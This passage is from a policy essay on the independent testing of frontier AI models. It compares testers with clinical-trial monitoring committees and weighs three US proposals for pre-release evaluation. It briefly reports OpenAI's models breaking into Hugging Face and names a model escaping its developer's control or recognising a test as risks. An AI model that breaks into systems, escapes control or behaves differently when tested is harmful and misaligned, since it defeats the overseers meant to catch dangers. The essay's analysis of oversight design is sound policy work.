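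In December 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease by raising "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 people. The committee recommended that Pfizer stop because 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer ended the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million.

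The committee had no veto, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to refuse the committee. The company had not seen the comparison, so it had no evidence to counter the committee's. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Pfizer was the superior and knew almost nothing, while the committee was the subordinate and had real authority. The FDA can also halt a trial, and Pfizer would have faced ruinous lawsuits if more patients had died after a written warning.

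Monitoring committees usually agree on statistical limits before a trial starts, partly because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a committee accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of five evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one over the whole trial is about 14%. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence at an early look than at the end. They can depart from the limits for a good reason, such as an unforeseen side effect.

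An AI developer and its testers could similarly agree that the developer will not release a model that crosses a certain line, such as completing Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview would have stayed below that line in April 2026, but the newer version would have crossed it a month later. If they had agreed on the line in March, the developer could not have used a rival's upcoming launch as a reason to tolerate the result in May.

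An observer can hold a developer to a safety threshold only if the developer cannot change it alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. According to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026), it dropped that categorical commitment in February 2026 and would now consider a pause only if it were leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe were material. The company may have had good reasons, since a pause by one developer might let a less careful one take the lead. But an outside tester could not have held Anthropic to the old promise unless the threshold had been part of a law, or of a contract that the company could not amend without the tester's agreement.

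Developers and testers also have to be able to measure what they put in the rule. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even ordinary terms can take years to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents count.

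AI testers also lack the monitoring committee's greatest advantage, which is knowing more than the party it oversees. A developer usually knows far more about its model than testers do, and if it dislikes a result, it can run its own tests and produce a more favorable one. Testers could keep some of their questions secret, as trials keep interim results secret, but the developer would still have the model and could run other tests on it.

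### Someone to tell, and protection from dismissal

When a company refuses to act, an observer needs to reach someone who can force it to. A right to escalate should name that person and set a time limit, because an observer who has to work out whom to call may lose days. It should also protect the observer if the company considers the call a breach of confidence.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress from both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the government could also restrict a risky model. If the bill passed, a tester without a veto could report a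 danger to officials who have one. But officials with that power may use it abruptly, as happened with the June 2026 export-control order.

An observer must also be able to keep her job after delivering bad news. The NTSB's five members serve five-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. This kind of legal protection may not keep someone in office while a court decides whether it applies. CAISI's directors have had less job security than NTSB members.

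A private auditor could have a contract for several years that bars the developer from dismissing her over her findings. That would protect her during the contract but not when it comes up for renewal, so a regulator might also choose her successor. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when plants could no longer choose them.

A government that dislikes its testers could protect them from dismissal on paper but still weaken them by withholding the money to fill vacancies. Congress told the NTSB to employ 445 people, but the agency had only 416 at the end of September 2025 and expected more to retire.

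### Three American proposals

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan argues that a mandatory evaluation of this kind is close to advisory. The developer would have to disclose the findings and might be liable for severe harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline would also weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of an automatic release, or funding that keeps pace with the number of models. She acknowledges that OpenAI's design avoids placing "a single government censor" between a company and its product.

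An extension can help with a temporary rush, like the three launches on 22 September 2026, but not with a permanent shortage of testing capacity. Suppose CAISI can examine four models a quarter and developers submit seven. If models go on sale when time runs out, three reach the public each quarter without a completed evaluation. If they have to wait, the queue grows by three each quarter and delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft of the main House bill on frontier AI would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

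Anthropic began with a tougher position, calling in June for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms, after Politico published the draft. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and that it threatened either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The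 danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

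Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the government should block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters may be irreversible.

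Both concerns are reasonable, and a short hold could address much of each. The Commerce Department could stop a release for, say, ten days on an evaluator's written finding, and would need a court order to go further. An official who wanted to punish a company could then do only limited damage, and a judge would have time to read the evidence before the model went on sale. The evaluator would have to be independent, however, because the department would learn of the danger only through her.

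The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change, within Executive Order 14409. The NSA both leads the work on the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, and no outsider checks for mistakes. The plan would add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on developers for money because their government contracts restrict outside work. Their involvement would make the assessment more credible, but federal agencies would keep the final decision on which models the scheme covers, and no one would gain new power over a release.

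| Proposal | Who decides about release | By when | If the tester runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a mandatory CAISI evaluation | Within a period that Congress would set | The developer can release the model without penalty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, unless a federal court blocks the model at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; the court rules later | The model can go on sale, or stay there, until the court orders otherwise |
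| Federation of American Scientists' plan | The developer; federal agencies decide only whether the scheme covers the model | Up to 30 days of government access, as under the current order | The developer can go ahead, because the order authorises no preclearance |

In all three, the release goes ahead even if the tester has not finished. That default suits a minor risk, but it gives developers little reason to speed up a slow examination. If testing were instead extended briefly by default whenever the developer had caused the delay, a company would gain nothing by handing over its model late.

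The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's draft, it would set standards for the evaluators. OpenAI has endorsed it. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

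### Matching rights to failures

An observer may need several of these rights at once. The right to a written reply is of little use to a tester who had only two days with the model, and the right to publish does not protect an auditor whom the developer can replace before she finishes.

| Right | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed time and scope | The developer grants access too late, or shows only its safest model | The testers lack the staff or skill to use the time |
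| Written reply before release | Executives ignore a finding, or later claim they never saw it | They refuse in writing and launch anyway |
| Route to someone who can act | The finding stays with people who would lose money by acting on it | The official does nothing, or overreacts |
| Publication without consent | The company buries a bad result | Few people read it, or attackers learn from it |
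| Protection from dismissal | The company or a politician removes an observer who brings bad news | They cut her budget or stop confiding in her |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Executives relax their standards as a launch approaches | The test misses the danger, or the model recognises the test |
| Short hold, which is a temporary veto | The model goes on sale before anyone with authority has studied the finding | False alarms delay safe models, and staff become more guarded |
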